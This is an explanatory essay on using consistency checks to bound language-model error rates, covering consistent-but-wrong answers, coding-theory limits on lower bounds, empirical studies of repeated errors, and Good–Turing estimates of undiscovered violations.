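Yuan and colleagues got their best results from a smaller model that they trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, although some violations remained. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. When they kept the reasoning but dropped the training penalty for inconsistency, the score still improved by 9.7%, so the gain in accuracy did not depend on the penalty.

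## Why consistent answers can all be wrong

A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and Marrakesch in German is consistent but wrong both times, because the capital is Rabat. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) uses this example to distinguish consistency from accuracy. A model's answers to every question in a probe set can be consistent and wrong in this way, so even a violation rate of zero gives no upper bound on the error rate.

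### The proof

The answer key is one consistent assignment of answers, but there are usually others. If a model's answers match one of the others, they break no relation, so the violation rate and the minimum repair are both zero. The error rate is the share of questions on which the model's answers differ from the key, and it is 100% if they differ on every question.

A model that answers every question correctly has no consistency violations, but a model that answers every question wrong can also have none. An upper bound on the error rate calculated from that result would have to hold for both models, so it can't be lower than 100%.

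A higher violation rate doesn't rule out a 100% error rate either. If a tester asks each of a set of open-ended questions twice, a model could give two different wrong answers to 30% of the questions and the same wrong answer both times to each of the other 70%. Its violation rate would be 30% and its error rate 100%. Changing the split between the two groups gives the same error rate with any violation rate from 0% to 100%.

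Yes/no questions are a partial exception. If the tester pairs each question with its negation, every violated probe contains exactly one right answer, so

*e* ≤ 1 − *V*/2.

If the violation rate *V* is 20%, the error rate can be at most 90%. This upper limit never falls below 50%, and it is weakest for the most consistent models. When *V* is zero, the error rate could be as high as 100%.

### Two models that are always wrong

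Suppose a model ranks the Nile, the Danube and the Thames by length in reverse order, with the Thames longest and the Nile shortest. It answers no to "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?", no to "Is the Danube longer than the Thames?" and no to "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" All three answers are wrong, but they satisfy transitivity because they fit a single ranking. Swapping the rivers in each question doesn't reveal the mistake, because the model then answers yes every time.

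Longer rankings work the same way. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight texts, and each gives 28 comparisons without a cycle. Only one ranking is right about every pair, and the average ranking is wrong about half of them. In Gupta and Kumar's worst case, 17 cycles proved that a judge had made at least five errors. A judge that ranked all eight texts in reverse order would make 28 errors and produce no cycles.

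A model can also invert every yes/no fact, as in the earlier negation probe about cats. It then gets every statement and every negation wrong while staying consistent. Ten facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of yes and no answers. If each negated statement gets the opposite answer, every combination passes all ten negation probes, but only one matches the answer key.

This ambiguity affected a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* for finding out what a language model knows. They searched models' internal activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. They reasoned that truth has this property and that few other features of a model are likely to share it. But this property doesn't determine which of the two values means "true", so in their evaluation they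 scored both readings against an answer key and kept the better one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the negation condition perfectly, even if it is unrelated to truth. They also showed that the problem occurs in practice, in one experiment by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Methods of this kind often learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

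Burns and colleagues point out that compound statements can expose a model that inverts every correct answer. Take the statements "Cats are mammals", "Penguins are mammals" and "Cats and penguins are both mammals". The correct answers are yes, no and no, so the inverted model answers no, yes and yes. These answers contradict each other because the third statement can't be true if the first is false. Implications can also expose the model, since it would place Geneva in France but not in Europe, even though France is in Europe.

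However, a model can avoid these contradictions and still have every basic fact wrong. If it answers no, yes and no to the three statements, it is wrong about both cats and penguins, but its answers are consistent and the third is right. In general, someone could pick any truth values for a set of unrelated facts, work out the compound statements from them by logic, and pass every logical test. Extra relations between the facts reduce the number of consistent assignments, but the model can still be wrong without contradicting itself as long as at least one remaining assignment differs from the answer key.

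### Where consistent errors come from

Language models make some errors that are consistent with one another. One source is a misconception that many people share. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that repeatedly named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The correct answer is magnesium, but blogs and informal articles often give aluminium, and a model may learn the mistake from them. Another repeated error was naming the new moon, instead of the full moon, as the phase when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun. The paper presents shared misconceptions as a possible explanation, since confirming it would require access to the training data.

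A single wrong belief can also affect many answers. A model that believes Marrakesh is the capital of Morocco may also say that the parliament is there and send a traveller there to find an embassy. These answers are consistent, so a tester who compares them won't find the error.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. Another clause tells a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees this clause without the definition takes the word in its usual sense, and wrongly concludes that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that is not on the list. It could make the same mistake in every other clause that uses the word.

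To study such errors, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some everyday words had new meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of questions about the redefined words wrong, compared with 15% of questions about words used in their usual sense. The figures for the stronger GPT-6 Astra were 37% and 4%.

Asking DeepSeek the same question again often produced the same mistake. Its first answer was wrong on 229 of the 761 invented-vocabulary questions, and on 93 of those (41%), ten further samples all repeated the wrong answer. A majority vote corrected only 38% of the 229 errors. Having the model explain the term before answering barely helped, because the explanation came from the same prior knowledge. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.8% with the model's own explanation, but to 96.6% with the real definition.

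Making a model's answers more consistent can also leave its underlying beliefs wrong. On the first of ten batches of BeliefBank statements, Kassner and colleagues' solver raised consistency from the unaided model's 73.2% to 98.2%, but it raised accuracy, measured by F1, only from 69.2 to 72.3. A later system of the same type, in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), improved consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points while accuracy stayed about the same.

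Some consistency comes from a lack of randomness. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated answers to the same question match and the disagreement rate *I* is zero. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove all disagreement between repeated answers without correcting the model's most likely answer.

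Training can have a similar effect. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to act as an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after this second stage on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted wrong answers to which the model assigned an average probability of at least 95% per word. The second stage multiplied these errors by 10 to 35. In Qwen3-8B, for example, they rose from 50 to 1,768, or from 0.4% to 13% of all its wrong answers. Across the assistant models, 68% of these errors recurred unchanged in all ten further samples.

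Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the assistant models the same plain prompts as the originals, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the originals. These models all have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest systems.

A model may also give consistent answers because it prefers a certain position in a list of options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options on a multiple-choice science test and found that this preference explained part of the agreement. Shuffling can expose a position preference but not a misconception.

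### Consistent errors in financial questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) made the most direct recent measurement in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which now have successors, on 200 random questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets consist of multiple-choice exam questions for financial analysts and market technicians, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

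The study varied the questions in up to ten ways. For example, it reordered or relabelled the options, paraphrased or translated the question, and added irrelevant text. Each kind of variation produced three new versions of a question. The consistency score is 1 if the model gives the same answer to the original and all three versions, and 0 if all four answers differ. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 0.8 or more as high. An observation is one question under one kind of variation, and there were 23,170 in total:

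| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The high-consistency group had a much lower error rate, but it was so large that it contained 60% of the wrong answers. In 942 of the group's 1,213 wrong observations (77.7%), the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. This share was 100% when the variation changed only the order, labels or wording of the options, and 68% for paraphrases.

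Consistent errors were most common where the model had to calculate a number, making up 83% of the errors on FinQA compared with 48% on the easier of the two analyst exams. This is surprising, since there are many more ways to get a number wrong than to pick a wrong option. A model that uses the wrong row of a table would make the same error in every version, but a model that answers correctly would also be marked wrong in every version if the answer key is wrong.

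Faulty answer keys can make correct answers look like errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and checked every apparent error by hand. Automatic scoring had marked seven correct answers as wrong across the two models. One key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was right. After the corrections, DeepSeek Flash had nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 had eight. For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, the model repeated the error in all three further samples. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that consistent errors remain after a careful check of the key.

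The financial study's 23,170 observations come from only about 800 questions. Each question appears under several kinds of variation and in several test set-ups, so the same mistake can count many times. The 60% figure is therefore less certain than the large total suggests.

The second limitation concerns the cut-off of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of observations that were both consistent and wrong hardly changed between cut-offs of 0.6 and 1, and conclude that these errors are not borderline. But their standard score for multiple-choice questions is based on entropy. It is about 0.59 when three answers agree and one differs, and the next possible score is 1, so any cut-off between those values selects the same multiple-choice questions. The result therefore shows little about how stable the errors are, and the repeated identical answers are better evidence.

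Each kind of variation also had its own score. A model could give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered but a different one when the question is translated, so the error would be consistent in one observation and inconsistent in another. Combining all ten kinds in one probe set would leave fewer errors that are consistent throughout.

### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan and colleagues used a stricter test that checked only one relation, that repeated answers to a question must agree. They took the model's most likely answer and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The number of errors that still counted as consistent fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so a test with only two or three samples would have counted many more.

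They then tested four methods of detecting errors on Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. All of these models date from 2024, so they are over two years old. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over four models and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science:

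| Method | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much the meaning varies between samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Use the probability the model assigned to its answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Train a classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result in the first row follows partly from the definition of consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected errors whose meaning did not vary between samples, so a method that measures this variation has nothing to detect. The last two rows are more informative because neither method relies on repeated sampling, yet both did worse on consistent errors. The classifier did best, but training it requires answers already labelled as right or wrong.

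Huang and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to errors selected in this way. The method in the first row scored 0.78 on their original models but only 0.51 on the assistant versions.

Consistent errors also made up a larger share of the errors in larger models. For Llama on the trivia questions, Tan and colleagues report these counts:

| Parameters | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Consistent share |
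|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,124 | 23,560 | 4.6% |
| 3 billion | 2,884 | 23,838 | 10.8% |
| 8 billion | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21.3% |
| 70 billion | 3,819 | 8,165 | 31.9% |

For Qwen2.5, the share of errors that were consistent rose from 6.9% with 3 billion parameters to 29.0% with 72 billion. Larger models made fewer errors, but the reduction came from the inconsistent ones. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, inconsistent errors fell by 65% and all errors by 51%. A tester who tracked only disagreement between samples would therefore tend to overestimate the improvement. The lower bound from repeated sampling has the same weakness, because consistent errors add almost nothing to *I*. It is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's largest models, because the financial study used newer models but did not compare sizes.

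### Sorting answers by risk

Consistent answers may still be more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced voting over several chains of reasoning, found that agreement correlated highly with accuracy on school mathematics problems. It suggested treating low agreement as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

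The financial study supports this reply. Answers in the low-consistency group were wrong almost six times as often as those in the high-consistency group. The high-consistency group contained 90% of the answers, so it would have contained about 90% of the errors if consistency were unrelated to correctness. It contained 60%. A reviewer who could check only a tenth of the answers would find about 40% of the errors by checking the low-consistency group, compared with about 10% by checking a random tenth.

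Agreement between samples can also work where other signals fail. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on the user's own device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on mathematics). Agreement across five samples was the only signal in the audit that worked robustly. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better than agreement for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence scored 0.96 and 0.94, and agreement with three more samples scored 0.77 and 0.79, although these results rest on 17 errors.

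How well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the model and the questions. For DeepSeek V4 Flash in Wu and Xiao's test, disagreement between ten samples scored 0.62 across all the questions but only 0.56 on the redefined everyday words, which caused the most errors. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family of models, from April 2025. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

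Even a signal that sorts answers well does not limit the total number of errors. Suppose two models each give 900 consistent and 100 inconsistent answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among 900 consistent answers | 9 (1%) | 360 (40%) |
| Wrong among 100 inconsistent answers | 30 (30%) | 80 (80%) |
| Total error rate | 3.9% | 44% |

For both models, a reviewer should check the inconsistent answers first. But the two models have the same number of inconsistent answers, so a tester without an answer key can't tell which has the higher error rate. Most of the difference in their errors is among the consistent answers, which the test doesn't flag.

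Differences this large occur in practice. In 77% of Ding's results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the model's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results, only slightly below the 52% for all of the model's results on the test. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement results and 42% of all its results. In the financial study, which measured consistency differently, 5.8% of highly consistent answers were wrong.

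## How many wrong answers a fixed probe set can expose

Before testing any model, a tester can work out the largest lower bound a probe set could produce. For example, if every probe is a yes/no question and its negation, the bound can't exceed 50%, even for a model that gets every answer wrong. This limit depends only on the questions and the relations between them, so it is the same for every model.

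### The largest possible lower bound

An error-correcting code is a set of permitted messages that differ enough from one another for a receiver to detect, and often correct, transmission errors. In Gui and Shen's comparison, the consistent assignments are the permitted messages, the answer key is the message sent, and the model's answers are the message received. The tester can't see the answer key but can count how many of the model's answers differ from the nearest consistent assignment, which is the minimum repair, *M*.

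Two properties of a code matter here:

- The covering radius, *R*, is the largest value that *M* can take for any possible set of answers.
- The minimum distance, *D*, is the smallest number of answers in which two different consistent assignments differ.

Since *M* is never more than *R*, the lower bound *M*/*n* on the error rate is never more than *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. The table gives these values for some common probes:

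| Probe | Consistent assignments | *R* | Largest lower bound | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no question and its negation | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 |
| Two yes/no questions, where one implies the other | 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 |
| Five wordings of a yes/no question | 2 | 2 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 |
| All three comparisons between three items | 6 | 1 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 |
| All six comparisons between four items | 24 | 1 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 |

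With five wordings, the answers are consistent only if they are all yes or all no. At most two answers can be in the minority, so at most two changes are needed to make all five consistent. The simpler bound *V*/*k* would reach only 20% here, because it counts one error per violated probe.

Comparing three items in pairs gives eight possible sets of answers. Six match a ranking and two form a cycle, which reversing any one answer breaks. The minimum distance between sets that match a ranking is 1, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only the comparison between them.

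None of these limits is above 50%. For negations, yes/no wordings and comparisons, this is because reversing every answer in a consistent assignment gives another consistent assignment. If more than half the answers must change to reach one consistent assignment, fewer than half must change to reach its reverse.

The limit is higher for questions with more options. If a question has four options, at least two of the answers to five wordings must match, so the tester has to change at most three (60%) to make them all agree. If the question is open-ended, all five answers can differ, so the tester may have to change four (80%).

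If a probe set consists of unconnected groups of questions, its covering radius is the sum of the groups' covering radii. A hundred separate negation pairs therefore have a covering radius of 100, half of their 200 answers. The set's minimum distance is the smallest minimum distance of any group, so for these pairs it is still 2.

### When the bound equals the error rate

If the number of wrong answers, *E*, is less than half the minimum distance, *D*, then the minimum repair is exactly *E*. Any consistent assignment other than the answer key differs from the key in at least *D* answers. The model's answers differ from the key in only *E*, so they differ from any other consistent assignment in at least *D* − *E*, which is greater than *E* when *E* is less than *D*/2. The key is therefore the consistent assignment closest to the model's answers. The smallest set of changes that makes the answers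 consistent changes only the *E* wrong ones, so it also identifies them.

If *E* is exactly half of *D*, the count is still right, but another repair may be just as short. Beyond that point the minimum repair can be too low. For five wordings of a yes/no question, it rises and then falls:

| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum repair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

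A tester who finds a minimum repair of 1 can't tell whether the model made one mistake or four.

The theorem guarantees little when applied to a large probe set as a whole. A set that asks about a hundred unrelated facts in five wordings each has a minimum distance of 5, so the guarantee covers at most two errors among the 500 answers. But the tester can apply the theorem to each fact separately and add the results. The total is then exact if the model gives wrong answers to at most two of the five wordings for each fact, which allows up to 200 errors.

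The bound can also be exact when the minimum distance is too small for the theorem to help. Gui and Shen analyse a single wrong answer in a set of yes/no facts where each rule links two facts. The outcome depends on how many facts would have to change if the wrong answer were true. Suppose all three of these statements are true:

1. Rex is a dog.
2. Rex is a mammal.
3. Rex is an animal.

If a model rejects only "Rex is a dog", its answers are consistent and the minimum repair is zero. If it rejects only "Rex is a mammal", the minimum repair is one, but the tester could either accept that Rex is a mammal or reject that Rex is a dog. If it rejects only "Rex is an animal", the minimum repair is to accept that statement, because the alternative is to change both of the other answers. One wrong answer can therefore go undetected, be counted but not identified, or be both counted and identified,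 depending on which fact the model gets wrong.

### A hundred facts, each asked two ways

Suppose a tester asks a model about 100 unrelated facts, each as a direct yes/no question and as its negation:

| Model's answers | Facts | Wrong answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong one way | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong both ways | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

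The model's true error rate is 90/200 = 45%. The minimum repair is 10 changes, one answer in each violated pair, so the lower bound is 10/200 = 5%. The largest bound this probe set can produce is 50%, for a model that contradicts itself on every fact. The other 80 wrong answers come in consistent pairs, so nothing in these 200 answers distinguishes them from correct ones.

### Ways to extend the set

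The tester can raise the bound by adding relations or questions. A new valid relation between existing questions can only remove consistent assignments, so the minimum repair can rise but never fall. New questions can't lower the minimum repair either, but they increase the number of answers it is divided by, so the bound on the error rate can fall.

The table shows how four versions of the test might turn out for the same model:

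| Version | Answers | True error rate | Minimum repair | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 200 | 45% | 10 | 5% |
| Three more wordings of each fact | 500 | 42% | 10 | 2% |
| Fifteen relations between facts | 200 | 45% | 40 | 20% |
| Known answers for 20 facts | 200 | 45% | 26 | 13% |

The second row adds more paraphrases and assumes that the model repeats its 40 mistaken beliefs in every new wording and answers the new wordings of the other 60 facts correctly. The paraphrases then expose no further errors, and the same ten errors are a smaller share of the answers. Paraphrases help if some wording changes the model's answer. The minimum repair would rise by 1 for each mistaken belief on which one new wording produced the right answer.

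**Relations between facts.** The third row assumes that some of the facts are related. The tester finds 15 implications, each linking a different mistaken belief to a different fact that the model answered correctly in both direct and negated form, and the model's answers break all 15. To repair a broken implication, the tester has to reverse both answers about one of the two facts. The 15 implications therefore add 30 changes to the minimum repair, and the tester doesn't have to ask the model any new questions.

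However, a conditional relation tests nothing when the model's answers don't meet its condition. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) checked rules such as "if sentence P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z". BERT, an early language model, broke such a rule on 4.5% of 100,000 groups of three sentences, and on 14.8% of the groups where its answers met the condition of at least one rule. This means that only about 30% of the groups tested any rule. In the extreme case, a model that answers no to everything satisfies every rule of the form "if the first answer is yes, so is the second".

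Testing only one kind of relation can miss errors because, as with ArbitrageForecaster, improvement on one relation can come with worse results on others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of negation probes with a gap of more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for probes based on Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities.

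A known answer is a consistency relation on a single question, requiring the model's answer to match the known one. For this reason, Li and colleagues write labelled examples and logical rules in the same notation, and they prove that if all the rules are labels, the violation rate equals the error rate. The answer key is then the only consistent set of answers, and the lower bound can be as high as 100%.

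A few known answers can expose more errors when other relations link them to further questions. The last row of the table assumes that the tester looks up 20 of the 100 facts and finds 8 mistaken beliefs, 2 facts with one wrong answer and 10 facts the model got right. Each known answer also fixes the answer to the negated question, so each mistaken belief adds 2 to the minimum repair. The facts with one wrong answer add nothing because they were already counted. Unlike the other extensions, looking up answers works even if the model never contradicts itself.

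### Small sets of varied relations

*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) is often cited as evidence that a few relations are enough. In its software experiment, students with three hours of training wrote 99 valid relations for five Java programs. The researchers then made 4,733 copies of the programs, each with one deliberate fault, and counted how many the relations caught.

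They compared the relations with two other methods. One detected a fault only if the program crashed, and the other compared every output with that of the correct program. On average, three to six relations, depending on the program, closed 90% of the gap between the two methods.

Liu and colleagues credit this result to "diverse" relations in their conclusion, but the numbers come from arbitrary groups of relations. They tested diversity in a separate experiment, in which four assessors sorted the relations into groups of similar ones. They then compared sets drawn from different groups with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the diverse sets caught significantly more faults and did so more reliably. When the assessors' results were pooled, the gain in the average number of faults was not significant for two of the five programs, although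 reliability improved for all five.

The advice to vary the relations is therefore reasonable, but the numbers don't apply to language models. A fault in a short program usually affects many inputs, and a tester only needs to catch it once. A language model can be wrong about one fact and right about a similar one, so a few relations that catch 90% of faulty programs may miss most of a model's wrong answers.

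### Disagreement between generated programs

Valentin and colleagues measured how much of a language model's error in writing programs can be detected from disagreement between those programs. They tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on two sets of Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task. For each task, they generated 1,000 inputs and, on each one, compared the outputs of two programs picked at random. They also compared the programs with a correct reference program to measure the true error.

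The table gives averages over the 16 models:

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Mean error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Mean disagreement | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Lower bound on error (half the disagreement) | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Detection rate | 69% | 66% |
| Mean error on tasks with no disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The lower bound accounts for about a fifth of the error on MBPP and just over a quarter on HumanEval. Allowing for cases where the random choice picked the same program twice raises the bounds only to about 6.7% and 3.1%.

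The detection rates look much better because they count tasks instead of wrong outputs. A detection rate is the share of tasks, among those with at least one wrong output, on which the programs disagreed at least once. A single disagreement in 1,000 comparisons is enough for a task to count as detected, so a detection rate of 69% doesn't mean that the test exposed 69% of the wrong outputs.

On MBPP tasks with no disagreement among the programs, their outputs were still wrong 18.7% of the time on average. Some of these errors may not be the models' mistakes, since Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs faulty.

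Disagreement was much better for ranking models than for measuring their error. Ranking the 16 models by how many tasks had a disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how many had an error, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval.

The researchers then varied the test for GPT-4o, changing one setting at a time:

| Setting | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval |
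|---|---|---|
| 2 programs per task | 40% | 33% |
| 10 programs | 72% | 70% |
| 50 programs | 81% | 82% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 71% | 73% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 81% | 76% |
| 100 inputs per task | 68% | 66% |
| 1,000 inputs | 71% | 73% |
| 10,000 inputs | 74% | 72% |

The rows for 10 programs, temperature 0.6 and 1,000 inputs all describe the same default settings, so the differences between them roughly show how much results vary by chance. Compared with that variation, increasing the inputs a hundredfold made little difference. Adding programs helped much more at first, but going from 10 to 50 added only about ten percentage points. Sampling more programs can't reveal a mistake that they all share, and on HumanEval, 50 programs did no better than 25.

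Raising the temperature can expose an existing error by producing a different program for comparison, but it can also create new errors that are easy to detect because they vary. The detection rate includes both effects, so a higher rate at temperature 1.0 doesn't prove that the test would find more of the errors the model makes at 0.2.

### Searching for violations

A tester can search for probes the model is likely to fail instead of choosing them at random. Fluri and colleagues compared the two approaches on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used positions without pawns or castling, in which rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The engine rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and its rating should be the same in every orientation. If two ratings differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more.

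One test used random positions. The other used a genetic algorithm to look for positions with large differences, and Fluri and colleagues ran it three times. The table gives the share of positions on which the ratings differed by more than each amount:

| Difference in rating | Random positions | Directed search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
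| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The reported ninefold increase fits the first run's result for differences above 0.75, and the rounded figures for the second run suggest an even larger ratio. But the advantage applies only to large differences. For differences above 0.05, the directed search found fewer failures than random testing, probably because the algorithm was searching for the largest differences.

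Directed search also worked on an older language model that Fluri and colleagues had trained to predict whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. The model rarely changed its decision when they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact in each case. It reversed half of its "no violation" decisions when they instead paraphrased the fact it gave the most weight.

Such searches become more useful as models improve and violations become rarer. But if the engine misjudges a position by the same amount in every orientation, no search over rotations and reflections will reveal the error.

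### Estimating the violations still to be found

Random testing has an advantage of its own: it lets the tester estimate how much remains to be discovered. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology, where researchers who have caught a sample of insects want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, is

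(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of insects caught).

This works because any insect in the sample could have been the last one caught, and the last one would have belonged to a new species only if no other insect in the sample belonged to that species. The share of insects that are the only one of their species in the sample therefore estimates the chance that the next insect caught will belong to a new species.

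Böhme applied this to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Each path through the program's code counts as a species. In one test of an image-reading program, the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the tool had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has exposed an error, this figure is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will, because an input that exposed an error would belong to a new species.

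Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random probes, groups the consistency violations by the fact involved, and finds 12 kinds that occur exactly once. The chance that the next random probe reveals a new kind is then about 1.2%. A related formula estimates the number of unseen kinds as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred once and *f*₂ is the number that have occurred twice. If eight kinds have occurred twice, the estimate is nine.

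The margin of error can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any mix of species. With *N* independent samples, the estimate is within

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − *γ*. For 1,000 probes and 95% confidence, that is about 16 percentage points, which makes an estimate of 1.2% almost meaningless. With 100,000 probes, the margin is 1.6 points. In practice the estimate is often much closer than the guarantee.

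The method also assumes that the chance of drawing each species stays the same throughout the test. Directed search breaks this assumption because it chooses what to sample based on what it has already found. Böhme's fuzzing tool does the same. The total number of paths estimated from its results fell from about 6,370 after 12 hours to 5,408 after a week. Böhme argues that this bias shrinks as a test goes on and new discoveries become rarer.

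Even a perfect Good–Turing estimate covers only the violations that the probe set can produce. Böhme points out that a net may not catch species smaller than its mesh, and that the guarantee depends on how well the checking tool recognises errors. In the example with 100 facts, suppose the tester draws negation probes at random 1,000 times and the model always gives the same answers. Each of the ten violations will occur about ten times, and almost certainly none will occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate will then be zero, correctly, because these probes have no more violations to find, but the 80 wrong answers that come in consistent pairs will remain undetected.

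## Assumptions and labels that give an upper bound

To put an upper limit on wrong answers that are consistent with each other, the tester needs information that the probes do not contain, either an assumption about how the errors arise or the correct answers to some of the questions.

### Three models with independent errors

Suppose several models answer the same yes/no questions. Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates and *e*₁₂ the share of questions that both get wrong. Both are right on a share 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + *e*₁₂, so their agreement rate is

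*a*₁₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

The tester can measure *a*₁₂ without an answer key, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. If the models' errors are independent, *e*₁₂ equals *e*₁*e*₂, and the formula becomes

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

That still leaves two unknowns in one equation. A third model gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first model is

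(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1)/(2*a*₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees on 82% of questions, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2*e*₁ is 0.8 or −0.8 and the error rate is 10% or 90%. Agreement rates can't distinguish these cases, because reversing every answer of every model leaves them unchanged. The tester has to assume that the models do better than chance, or look up a few correct answers. The formula also works for models with different error rates. If models 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, their error rates are 5%, 10% and 20%.

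The result is reliable only if the models' errors are independent. Suppose all three models fail together on a tenth of the questions and make independent errors on 10% of the rest. They always agree on the first tenth and each pair agrees on 82% of the others, so each pair's overall agreement is 83.8%. The formula then gives an error rate of 8.9%, but the true rate is 19%. The estimate is too low because shared mistakes increase agreement, and higher agreement lowers the formula's estimate.

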